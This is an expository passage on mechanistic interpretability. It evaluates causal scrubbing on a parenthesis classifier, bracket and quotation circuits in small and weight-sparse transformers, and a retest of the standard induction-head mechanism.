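The unaltered model's loss, $L_{\text{model}}$, was 0.0003. Randomly shuffling the model's outputs among the strings gave a loss, $L_{\text{random}}$, of 4.30. The simplest hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of 0.52, so it recovered (4.30 − 0.52) / (4.30 − 0.0003), or 88%, of the loss.

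### From 88% to 72%

The researchers then corrected the hypothesis and made it more detailed:

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 test for equal counts; 2.1 tests nesting | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also test whether the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, with the inputs to 1.0 and 2.0 specified | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
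| As in row two, with the input to 2.1 split by position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with an adjusted nesting test | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Full account, combining rows three and five | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The first correction concerns strings like `))((`, the string used for head 2.0 in the trial above. These strings have equal numbers of each bracket but start with `)`, and head 2.0 treats them as unbalanced. Its output therefore pushed the model towards classifying a balanced reference string as unbalanced. Once the hypothesis included the first bracket, the method no longer used these strings when the reference string was balanced. The loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65, and the loss on unbalanced strings fell slightly.

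The model checks the first bracket even though the check is logically redundant. If a string has equal counts and starts with ")", the depth, counted from right to left, must be −1 just before the count reaches that bracket, so the nesting test already rejects the string. Nobody could have deduced that the model makes this check from the task or from the model's verdicts, which would be the same without it.

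Next, the researchers claimed that heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely only on head 0.0's output at position 1 and on whether the bracket there is "(". This recovered 88%. As a control, they used head 0.0's output from a random string to test whether it mattered on these paths at all, and the score fell only to 84%. They judged the difference significant, but a central step in the proposed algorithm accounted for just four percentage points. Adding the claim that head 0.0 encodes the share of "(" along a single direction left the score almost unchanged.

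The full account recovered 72%. Its loss of 1.22 is close to the sum of the losses for its two halves, 0.53 and 0.68, so the errors in the two halves seem to have added up. The full test was also very demanding, because a single trial could combine pieces from as many as 51 strings.

Some of the remaining error may come from head 1.1, which the account leaves out. The researchers had early evidence that this head detects some nesting failures and copies the information to position 1, where head 2.0 reads it. That would explain why head 2.0 often reacted to strings that failed only the nesting test.

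### What head 2.1 responds to

The score fell furthest when the researchers split up the input to head 2.1. If the head depends only on whether each position passes the nesting test, its input at position 7 can come from any string that passes at position 7, its input at position 8 from any string that passes at position 8, and so on. Replacing the inputs this way recovered 77% of the loss, and the errors were very uneven, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings.

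Part of the reason is that head 2.1 reacts to a failure at any position. Suppose 2% of the inputs that pass the simple test still carry some evidence of imbalance. For a string of 40 brackets, the chance of drawing none of these inputs is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so more than half of the balanced strings would be wrongly flagged as unbalanced.

These false alarms occurred because head 0.0 doesn't attend only to its own position and later ones. It also gives some attention to earlier brackets, which the simple nesting test ignores. The researchers replaced $p_i$ with an adjusted share,

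$$p^{\text{adj}}_i = b\, p_{\text{before}} + (1 - b)\, p_i$$

where $p_{\text{before}}$ is the share of "(" among the brackets before position $i$, and $b$ is the fraction of attention that goes to them. The value of $b$ depends on the position and the length of the string, and the researchers estimated it from the head's attention patterns.

In the string `((((()`, the part from position 5 to the end is `()`, so $p_5$ is 0.5 and the simple test passes. But all four earlier brackets are "(", so if $b$ is 0.6, the adjusted share is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and head 2.1 receives evidence of imbalance. Causal scrubbing could swap this input into a balanced string under the simple hypothesis, but not under the adjusted one. With the adjusted hypothesis, the score rose to 84%.

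The adjustment also explains why head 2.1 misses some failures. The string `)))))(` ends in a "(" that nothing closes, so the simple test fails at position 6. With the same $b$ of 0.6, the adjusted share there is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which passes. The model still classifies this string correctly because heads 1.0 and 2.0 detect the unequal counts.

The adjusted test can't give a wrong verdict when it is combined with the equal-count test. If half of all the brackets are "(", then the brackets before position $i$ and those from $i$ onwards can't both be more than half "(". Head 0.0 gives each later bracket more attention than each earlier one, so the later part always determines the result. The simple and adjusted tests therefore agree on every string with equal counts, and the other heads reject the rest.

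This is the most convincing part of the case study because the researchers found a flaw in their description, traced it to a measurable feature of head 0.0's attention, and improved the score by correcting the description.

### What the percentages leave out

The researchers acknowledged that if they had stopped at their first result, 88%, they would not have known that the check on the first bracket was missing. Causal scrubbing penalises a wrong feature only when its value differs from that of the right one, and here the two usually matched. For the same reason, Redwood Research warned that the method can't distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the data. Adding strings on which they differ would help, but the researcher must already have thought of the second feature.

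The scale itself is also misleading. Someone who ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) \approx 0.573$$

This is less than half of the full account's 1.22. On the researchers' scale, the constant guess recovers 87%, one percentage point less than their first hypothesis.

The constant guess scores so well because the zero point is set at a very high loss, 4.30. Shuffling the verdicts makes 39% of them wrong, but each is still given with near certainty. The loss is therefore about 11 per wrong verdict, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of around 1 in 60,000. Anything that avoids such extreme confidence will recover most of the loss, even if it is unrelated to how the model works.

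The researchers chose this baseline because they wanted to explain the guesses the model actually makes. Having no idea how those guesses relate to the strings corresponds to the hypothesis that they are unrelated, which shuffling tests. The researchers also cautioned that the percentage means little as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

They pointed out the comparison with a constant guess themselves in a later comment, and said it should have been in the original write-up. But they still thought the explanation was meaningful. The scrubbed model keeps the original's extreme confidence, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss, and they expected that rescaling its outputs to be less confident would make it much better than a constant guess. This is plausible, since the scrubbed model was right on 82% of strings under the full account, and always answering "unbalanced"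 would be right on only 74%. However, they gave no results for a rescaled model, and 82% is less than a third of the way from 74% to the original model's near-perfect accuracy.

The rescaling argument applies equally to all the hypotheses, so it doesn't weaken the comparisons between them. Adding the first bracket clearly improved the account, and the adjusted nesting test was better than the simple one. But the percentages don't measure how much of the model's computation the account explains.

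### Wrong explanations that pass

A high score can also come from a hypothesis that makes hardly any claim. If the hypothesis is only that the model's output indicates whether the string is balanced, causal scrubbing can only swap the output for one balanced string with the output for another. The loss doesn't change, so the hypothesis recovers 100%, although it contains no information about any head. The later hypotheses claimed much more, so the researchers didn't treat the fall from 93% to 72% as a step backwards.

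More specific hypotheses normally permit more swaps and score lower, but one exception worried the researchers. They split the input to head 2.1 at each position into four parts and drew each part from a different string. With the simple nesting test, this raised the score from 77% to 84%. A single string that passed the test might still carry evidence of imbalance, but mixing in parts of other strings diluted it. The researchers concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because the hypothesis also allowed all four parts to come from the same string, which would return the score to 77%.

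The researchers proposed handling such cases by adding an adversary, who could require that parts be sampled together or make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changed the score most. This would have caught the problem here, but the proposal remained unfinished because they didn't yet know how to combine two hypotheses that divide the model's computation in incompatible ways.

Redwood Research described another way for an incomplete explanation to score well. A model may have a useful rule of thumb and a separate component that suppresses it when it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the second component only hurts performance. If the hypothesis leaves that component out, scrubbing removes its harmful effect, and the resulting gain can mask the loss from omitting something useful elsewhere. Head L10H7 in GPT-2 small, which suppresses copying, is an example of such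 a component.

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small artificial programs whose workings they knew in advance. One test showed that the method can work as intended. The program added four digits in a fixed order, and they scored 24 hypotheses about that order. The correct order and its equivalents had a loss of zero, and the loss increased with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

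They also found false hypotheses that passed. One program was supposed to add up a list of numbers, but always gave an answer that was 2 too high. The last number in each list was either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The false hypothesis was that the program ignored this last number, so causal scrubbing replaced it at random:

| Last number in the list | Replacement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (half of all cases) | 1 for 1, or −1 for −1 | 2 |
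| 1 (a quarter of cases) | −1 | 0 |
| −1 (a quarter of cases) | 1 | 4 |

The average error is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, the same as before. The hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss, even though the program does use the last number. Scheurer and colleagues call this cancellation. It is more likely when the model makes many mistakes, because a swap can then accidentally correct some of them. The parenthesis classifier made almost no mistakes on the random strings, so swaps could correct very few.

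*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at the loss on each input, which would have revealed the problem. A commenter on the post suggested going further and comparing the scrubbed model's outputs directly with the original's, without using the correct labels. The argument against this is that a model's outputs contain some random noise, which an explanation of why the model does well shouldn't have to reproduce. The commenter replied that a component with no net effect on performance in one dataset may be important in another, so a good explanation should include it. The commenter's argument seems stronger when the aim is to describe what a head does, though average loss is easier to defend as a measure when the question is only why the model performs well on a particular dataset.

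A related approach makes swaps that should change the answer, whereas causal scrubbing checks only that permitted swaps leave performance intact. For example, if head 2.0 carries the equal-count result, replacing its output with its output on a string with unequal counts should change the model's answer from "balanced" to "unbalanced". *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind this approach, which treats an explanation as a simpler algorithm that must be faithful to the details of the model.

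### Shlegeris's doubts

A few months after Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's inventors, wrote in the comments that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the percentages. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. But he and his colleagues got lower scores, and he couldn't tell whether their explanations had minor omissions or were mostly wrong. He proposed judging explanations by whether they help with some other task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

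The adjusted nesting test predicts which strings head 2.1 will miss. If the researchers could use it to write strings that the whole parenthesis classifier mislabels, they would show that they understood something about the model that its accuracy on random strings doesn't reveal. They suggested that a more exact description of head 0.0's attention might make this possible, but did not report trying it.

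Discussing the pitfalls post, Shlegeris also regretted that he and his colleagues had presented the method as a test of hypotheses. He preferred to think of it as deriving one strong prediction from a hypothesis, that making all the permitted swaps together will leave average performance unchanged. If the prediction fails, something is wrong with the hypothesis, but the hypothesis may still be false if the prediction succeeds, since false hypotheses can make true predictions.

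None of the accounts of the parenthesis classifier yielded a fully accurate prediction, so all of them seem incomplete. The scores don't establish how close the best one is to being complete.

In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available, but he valued it mainly for its negative results, which had helped persuade his team to abandon interpretability research. He thought other researchers had not taken up the method partly because it is awkward to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad, which in his view they are. He also believed that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy examples.

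Another commenter replied that researchers had used causal scrubbing with reasonable success on several very small models, including models that do modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up well. This is compatible with Shlegeris's view, which was about larger models. These successes suggest that the low scores weren't simply due to a defect in the method.

### Why several explanations can fit

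Even a perfect score would not show which explanation is correct. Causal scrubbing uses a hypothesis only to group inputs that should be interchangeable. Two hypotheses that group the inputs the same way allow the same swaps and get the same score.

A model could run the equal-count test, for example, by subtracting the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones and checking for zero, or by computing the share of "(" and checking for one half. Both methods divide the strings into the same two groups, so swapping the output of head 2.0 within a group can't distinguish them. To choose between them, the researchers had to look inside the earlier step. Head 0.0 spreads its attention roughly evenly over later positions, and attention weights always sum to one, which is evidence that this model uses shares.

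A more detailed hypothesis can sometimes distinguish between such alternatives. If the hypothesis is only that part of a model sorts a list, causal scrubbing can't show which sorting method that part uses. But if the hypothesis matches each step of a particular method to a component, it may fail the test because the model's intermediate results differ from that method's.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether this problem goes away when researchers apply the field's usual criteria thoroughly. It persisted in the multilayer perceptrons they trained on simple logical functions, which were small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the same network under causal tests, and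 one algorithm could match different subspaces of its activations.

These networks had no attention heads, and the results don't show how many explanations would fit the parenthesis classifier. But they do show that passing a causal test doesn't make an explanation unique, even when researchers can check all the alternatives. In larger models, researchers can check only the alternatives they think of. The same concern applies to weaker evidence. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can produce plausible-looking artefacts. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon.

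As one response, Méloux and colleagues discuss requiring an explanation to meet several complementary criteria. In the parenthesis classifier, the account of head 0.0 comes closest to doing so. The head's attention patterns and its opposite outputs for "(" and ")" both suggest that it computes the share of opening brackets, and the swaps along the predicted direction did no further damage. The account of head 2.1 has less support. The adjusted test improved the score and fits the head's misses, but the researchers described their explanation of its inputs as especially vague and had not worked out which MLP neurons turn the shares into test results.

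## Small and sparse models with reported quotation and bracket circuits

The parenthesis classifier's only task was to judge brackets. Researchers have also reported components that close brackets or quotation marks in small models that predict ordinary text or code. These are the best positive cases so far, though the evidence is much stronger for some parts of them than for others.

### A bracket head in a two-layer language model

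In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters, trained on a broad mixture of text. They concluded that head 1:5 (layer 1, head 5, counting from zero) specialises in closing brackets and quotation marks.

Their main tool was a measure of how complex a head is. To estimate it, they repeatedly made small changes to the head's weights, left the rest of the model alone and recorded how much the loss rose on average:

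$$\hat{\lambda} = n\beta \,(\text{average loss after the changes} - \text{original loss})$$

Here $n\beta$ is a constant, set to 30. The changes are random, but the sampling favours those that stay close to the trained weights and keep the loss low. If the coefficient is low, the weights can vary in many ways without raising the loss much, so it takes little information to specify what the head does. The coefficient is "refined" because it covers one part of the model, or one kind of text, instead of the whole model on all text.

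Induction and bracket heads ended training with low coefficients, while heads that had memorised many common phrases had high ones. Among the phrase-memorising heads in layer 1, which included 1:5, the number of memorised patterns explained about 81% of the variation in the coefficient. This is consistent with 1:5 following a simple rule but can't show what the rule is. Wang and colleagues warn that the estimate assumes the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which they can't verify, and they trust the ranking of heads more than the values.

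Wang and colleagues labeled each head by ablating it. They replaced the head's output with its mean and searched 100,000 samples of text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program then tried to match each of these tokens to a pattern, checking first for induction, then brackets, then phrases with a gap (such as "keep … safe"), and finally unbroken phrases. Each head got the label that matched the most tokens.

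For head 1:5, brackets covered 98% of the cases. The label fit the other two heads described as bracket heads much less well. For head 1:3, brackets covered 43% of the cases, mostly in a very broad sense that included "neither … nor" and "Why … ?", and the head also helped with abbreviations such as "N.A.S.A." For head 0:7, the figure was only 23%, and its attention was diffuse. Partway through training, it had been helping to complete words such as "Fitzgerald".

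Copying alone can't explain head 1:5. The head attends mainly to the opening bracket that the next token will close, and copying "(" would not produce ")". Straight quotation marks remain ambiguous because the opening and closing marks are the same character. But the program checked for induction first, so simple induction can account for very few of the 1,000 cases.

The classification doesn't rule out recency, however. The program checked that the brackets in between were properly nested, but it did not separate the cases where an inner pair had already closed. It also looked only at places where removing the head made predictions worse. If 1:5 wrongly promotes ")" when no bracket is open, removing it there would improve predictions, so the list would not include those cases.

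Wang and colleagues then tested 1:5 on artificial sentences. Ablating it sharply raised the loss on `)`. To test nested brackets, they measured the loss on `")` in sentences containing `("...")`. They replaced the outputs of the phrase-memorising heads in layer 0 with their means, but only where those outputs fed into 1:5, and this also raised the loss. On sentences with a single pair of brackets, the same change had little effect by the end of training. So 1:5 seems to depend on those layer 0 heads when brackets are nested.

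As far as they knew, this was the first circuit for recognising nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. The evidence that 1:5 helps to close brackets is good, and much better than the evidence for Panchal's head. The test does not fully support the claim about nesting, because both pairs in `("...")` close together, so the model never has to ignore an inner pair that has closed and return to the outer one. The minimal pair proposed for Panchal's head, `A (B, (C) D` and `A (B) (C) D`, would test this directly.

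### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models so that their components would be easier to find.

In an ordinary (dense) model, nearly every weight is non-zero. A head can read from every direction in the residual stream, and the model can spread a concept such as "open bracket" over many of them. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron or attention channel (one of the numbers in a head's query, key or value vector) has so few connections in these models that a researcher can follow them one by one.

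They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest set of parts that could do each one. Their pruning method replaces every other part with its average over the training data and adjusts which parts it keeps until the loss on the task is 0.15, compared with about 0.69 for guessing at random between the two tokens. Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that were equally good at predicting code.

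The researchers then chose three of these circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each one. Two of them handle quotation marks and brackets.

### Choosing the closing quotation mark

In the quotation task, a string in the code begins with `("` or `('`, and the model has to choose between `")` and `')`. Each of these is a single token, so the opening and closing tokens are different. This removes the ambiguity that made copying look like pairing in Panchal's model.

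The circuit has two steps:

1. The first MLP writes two signals at the opening token. A "quote detector" is positive for both `("` and `('`. A "quote type" signal is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
2. Head 82 in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. From the end of the string, it attends to the opening token and brings back the type. A positive value raises `")` and a negative one raises `')`.

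The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) connected by 9 weights, and it does the task almost perfectly. The QK side finds a quotation mark, and the OV side outputs its type.

The head's query is practically constant. When Gao and colleagues fixed it at one value across all the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 in a zeroing control. So the head, as described, attends to any opening mark, whether or not its quotation is still open. This is enough if the text contains only one opening mark.

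A harder test would include an earlier string with the other type of quotation mark, as in `print('a')` followed by `print("b`. If the circuit is complete, the head should divide its attention between `('` and `("`, and the signals for the two types should partly cancel. A preference for recent tokens would reduce this cancellation, and Gao and colleagues found that some key channels in their models grow steadily through the text and so favour later positions.

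Some evidence suggests that the full head does better than this. On ordinary training text, one of the channels it writes to was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero outside strings. The nine weights don't explain the return to zero, because the opening mark is still in the text after the string closes and its key hasn't changed. But the main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the other 32 may include whatever switches the signal off. Gao and colleagues picked this channel as an unusually clean example, and other channels were less clean.

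### Counting open brackets

In the bracket task, the model must close a flat list with `]` or a nested list with `]]`. The circuit for this task comes from a different model and has three steps. Gao and colleagues were only "reasonably confident" about this circuit.

The first is detection. The embedding of `[` activates a value channel in head 125 of layer 2, which works as an open-bracket detector.

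Head 125 then counts. Its queries are nearly zero and its keys are constant, so it attends about equally to every token so far. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are opening brackets, it writes a depth signal proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{open}_j = \frac{k}{n}$$

where $\text{open}_j$ is 1 if token $j$ is an opening bracket and 0 otherwise.

Finally, head 80 in layer 4 turns this graded signal into a decision. It uses the depth signal as its query $q$. In this model, the attention sink is a learned constant $s$ in the softmax rather than a position in the text:

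$$A_j = \frac{e^{q k_j}}{e^{s} + \sum_m e^{q k_m}}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key at position $j$. In a flat list, $q$ is small, so the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. In a nested list, $q$ is large enough to draw attention away from the sink, and the head writes a signal that makes `]]` more likely.

The two heads carry out the task together, but neither matches an opening bracket to a closing one. A search for heads that attend from the end of a list to its opening bracket would have missed both. Head 125 spreads its attention roughly evenly, like head 0.0 in the parenthesis classifier and the uniform-attention models of Wen and colleagues.

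This description also simplifies the model. It uses 6 channels, which have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues left out another 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that they judged redundant, and strengthened some of the remaining signals to compensate. They checked one of these simplifications by replacing a later layer's contribution to the depth signal with a multiple of head 125's. The loss on training text rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. The later layer was therefore mostly, but not entirely, amplifying the same signal.

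### What pruning can and can't establish

The pruned circuits pass a sufficiency test by construction, because the method keeps searching until the loss reaches 0.15. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the tasks collapsed.

Together these results are stronger evidence than ablation alone, but a search over thousands of nodes can find a set that produces the right answers in a different way from the model. A replication titled *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, tested for this problem in models trained on simple stories, though it did not cover quotation marks or brackets. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of its three tasks, but only some of them did on the third.

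The replication then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. The larger size of the nonsense circuit is somewhat reassuring, but the model should not contain a circuit for the nonsense task at all.

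A pruned circuit can also use a different mechanism from the full model. In the pronoun task, one head in the full model attended from the last word to the name. In the pruned version, the same head attended equally to everything and still gave the right answer, because its remaining value channels were active on little besides names. This is a particular problem when a pruned circuit is used to support claims about where a head attends in the full model.

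Another experiment used sentences with two names of opposite gender, where the pronoun should match the first name. A circuit could get these right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the gender opposite to the second name's. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely, while the full model gave the right pronoun 81% of the time.

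Pruning can make a circuit look better than it is, partly because the final normalisation step rescales whatever is left. If a few surviving nodes push weakly in the right direction, the rescaling turns their weak signal into a confident answer. When the replication fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well.

Most of these experiments set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Gao and colleagues used averages, which the replication acknowledges may be more faithful. They also traced the quotation and bracket circuits by hand and checked their descriptions with activation patching, but they accept that their circuits don't fully meet causal scrubbing's standard. They found it much harder to preserve performance when they replaced the supposedly irrelevant nodes with values from random text instead of averages.

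### Predicting the model's mistakes

The bracket circuit has a better kind of support, because Gao and colleagues used it to work out how to make the model fail. If the model estimates nesting depth from the average number of opening brackets per token, an unmatched `[` in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the model treat the list as nested. Making a nested list very long should lower the average and make the model treat it as flat.

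Both attacks worked. With the right comment, the model closed a flat list with `]]`, and on long nested lists it predicted `]`. The second failure varied with the strength of the depth signal. The full model also failed on the long lists, so pruning can't have caused the failure.

The following numbers are invented, with a threshold of 0.15, but they show how the averaging works:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit predicts | Correct |
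|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Short nested list after 30 tokens of other code | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |

A correct prediction of a new failure is stronger evidence than a fit to known examples because the rival explanations don't predict it. The model closes ordinary lists correctly, so any mechanism that closes lists correctly fits those examples. Bayes' rule makes the difference explicit:

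$$\frac{P(\text{averaging} \mid \text{result})}{P(\text{exact counting} \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{averaging})}{P(\text{exact counting})} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{averaging})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{exact counting})}$$

On an ordinary list, both mechanisms give the right answer nearly every time, so the last fraction is close to 1 and the result barely changes the odds. Suppose averaging has a 90% chance of failing on a long list and exact counting has a 10% chance. A failure then multiplies the odds in favour of averaging by nine. The researchers also couldn't have adjusted their explanation to fit an error they hadn't yet seen. Shlegeris had proposed this kind of test for explanations in general.

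The comment attack is good evidence that the model counts brackets without checking whether they belong to the list. It doesn't show that the model averages, because a model that counted brackets exactly but treated comments as code would also be fooled by an extra `[`. The failure on long lists is better evidence of averaging, because exact counting doesn't predict it.

The model may instead fail on long lists because it loses information about distant brackets. The test in the last row of the table would distinguish this explanation from averaging. Adding unrelated code before a short nested list lowers the average without changing the distance to the list's brackets. The model should still close the list correctly if distance is the problem, but fail if it averages over the whole text. In the sparse model, the match between the failures and the depth signal already favours averaging, but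 this would be a cleaner test.

The quotation circuit has no comparable result. Gao and colleagues expressed more confidence in it, and its wiring is much simpler, but text with two types of quotation mark is an obvious place to look for a failure predicted from the circuit.

### How much carries over to dense models

Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness isn't limited to sparse models, which seems right, but it is weaker evidence that the dense models use the same mechanism. Nobody has identified a depth signal in them that fades as the list gets longer, so they might be averaging or just losing information about distant brackets. The test with unrelated code would be more useful here, and it needs no access to the model's weights. Someone could try a version of it on GPT-2 small, where the search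 for a head that tracks brackets was inconclusive.

For quotation marks, the researchers tried to connect the two kinds of model directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense four-layer model, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. The sparse model developed a quotation circuit similar to the one above. They then gave the dense model a double-quoted string, calculated how the sparse model's quote-type signal would change if the string were single-quoted, and added the translated change to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

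The dense model therefore has a direction in its activations that controls which mark it predicts. The experiment doesn't show that one head moves this information, or that a dense model's heads divide the task as the sparse model's do. Training also rewarded the sparse model for matching the dense one, which makes some correspondence unsurprising. A similar intervention had a smaller effect when the task was to choose between a colon and a new line.

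The same tokens tend to be hard for dense and sparse models, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different random starting points. That suggests similar abilities, but models can make similar errors for different reasons. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a large fraction of the weights in sparse models, but not in dense ones, can be explained one at a time.

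Gao and colleagues hope that their sparse circuits will suggest what to look for in larger models. They don't expect to replace dense models with sparse ones, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation for the same ability. They also acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Even in their small models, the circuits for harder tasks included nodes that had several functions, and they thought it would be hard to trace the bracket circuit without already having the bracket task in mind.

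## The standard account of induction heads retested

A pruned circuit can give the right answers through a different mechanism from the full model's. Similarly, an explanation of an ordinary head can correctly describe what the head does but get the mechanism wrong. Induction heads are the best-documented example. They attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and raise its logit, and this description has held up well. In the standard account of the mechanism, a single previous-token head supplies the keys. That account did much worse when Redwood Research's team tested it with causal scrubbing in 2022.

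The team used a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. They identified two induction heads, 1.5 and 1.6, by their attention patterns on text such as "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". The tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and these heads attended from a later "urs" to an earlier "ley". In the first layer, head 0.0 attended mostly to the previous token.

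### Three claims, tested separately and together

The researchers first measured how much heads 1.5 and 1.6 contribute. They picked tokens after which induction usually predicts better than simple statistics about which token follows which, and measured the loss only on predictions made from those tokens. The intact model's loss was 0.160. When they replaced the two heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on an unrelated text, the loss rose to 0.213. The heads therefore reduce the loss by 0.053, and each hypothesis is scored by the share of this reduction that remains after scrubbing.

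This scale is easier to interpret than the one for the parenthesis classifier. A score of 0% means that the hypothesis preserves no more of the model's performance than giving the induction heads the wrong text would.

The standard mechanism makes a claim about each of an induction head's three inputs:

- The values come directly from the token embeddings.
- The queries also come directly from the token embeddings.
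- The keys come from the previous-token head.

To test the first claim, the researchers computed the values using the real text's embeddings and the unrelated text's first-layer outputs. This recovered 90%. The same swap for the queries recovered only 51%. For the keys, they kept only what head 0.0 copies from the previous token and took that head's attention weights from the unrelated text. This recovered 79%. Making all three changes together recovered 35%, equivalent to a loss of about 0.194.

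The combined score is close to the product of the separate ones, 0.90 × 0.51 × 0.79 ≈ 0.36, and the same is true of every later version of the hypothesis. The three errors therefore seem to have interacted little. The largest error was in the queries, which look like the simplest part of the mechanism.

Some of the researchers behind "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" guessed roughly the right score when Redwood's team described the experiment to them. The low score contradicts the common belief that the two-head mechanism is how induction heads work. It is consistent with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, which presented that mechanism as a minimal version.

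### What the standard account left out

Redwood's team then added to the account in stages:

| Version of the account | Values | Queries | Keys | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mechanism | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| Typical effects of all first-layer heads added | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left intact for queries and keys | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
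| Three of them treated as reading only the current token, for queries | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| Some exceptions to previous-token attention added | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

The first addition accounts for the many first-layer heads that attend strongly to the current token. Each adds a transformed copy of that token to the residual stream, and an induction head can learn to read the copy as well as the original embedding. The researchers still took the first-layer attention patterns from the unrelated text, so the induction heads could use only the first-layer heads' typical behaviour.

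The second addition allows for longer matches. The token "D" comes before "urs" each time, so an induction head that checks both tokens has better evidence that "ley" comes next than one that checks only "urs". The researchers tried several sets of recent positions, and the last three were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the benefit.

To reach 91%, they stopped scrubbing head 0.0 and three other first-layer heads, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, on the paths to the queries and keys. Heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 often attend to every copy of the current token. For example, from the last " Democratic" in one text, head 0.2 attended to all the earlier ones. The earlier tests had damaged this head's output by using its attention pattern from an unrelated text, which would direct it to whatever tokens were in other positions.

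Leaving the heads alone fixed this, but it amounts to the claim that these heads matter in some unspecified way.

The 86% version specifies what the three heads contribute. In the first layer, every copy of " Democratic" has the same embedding, so a head that attends to five copies writes the same thing as one that attends only to the current token. The researchers split each head's output into two parts, the part it would write if it attended only to the current token and the remainder. They then took the remainder from the unrelated text. The query score fell only from 98% to 97%. Most of the drop from 91% to 86% came from the keys, where the earlier restrictions on head 0.0 applied again.

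Redwood's team preferred this version because it makes more claims about the mechanism and permits more extreme swaps. That seems right, and the five points this version loses also have a known source, whereas the 91% version gives no information about what the intact heads are doing.

The 89% in their introduction comes from an extra refinement in the appendix. Head 0.0 doesn't always attend to the previous token. In "I've", where the tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe in two, it attends from "ve" back to "I", skipping the apostrophe. It also behaves differently after "a" or "an", after several kinds of quotation mark, and at a full stop or "to". The researchers labelled these positions atypical and swapped attention patterns only between positions with the same label. They admitted that this was crude, since the head's behaviour varies from one atypical position to another.

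The tokenizer splits these quotation marks into two tokens, so skipping them could help a head gather information about recent words, whether or not the head has anything to do with quotations. The unusual attention around the marks is therefore not enough on its own to call 0.0 a quotation head.

### The same heads under a stricter score

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, retested the account in what appears to be the same model, with the same head numbers. Path patching is a simpler form of causal scrubbing that tests which routes through the model matter, but not what information they carry.

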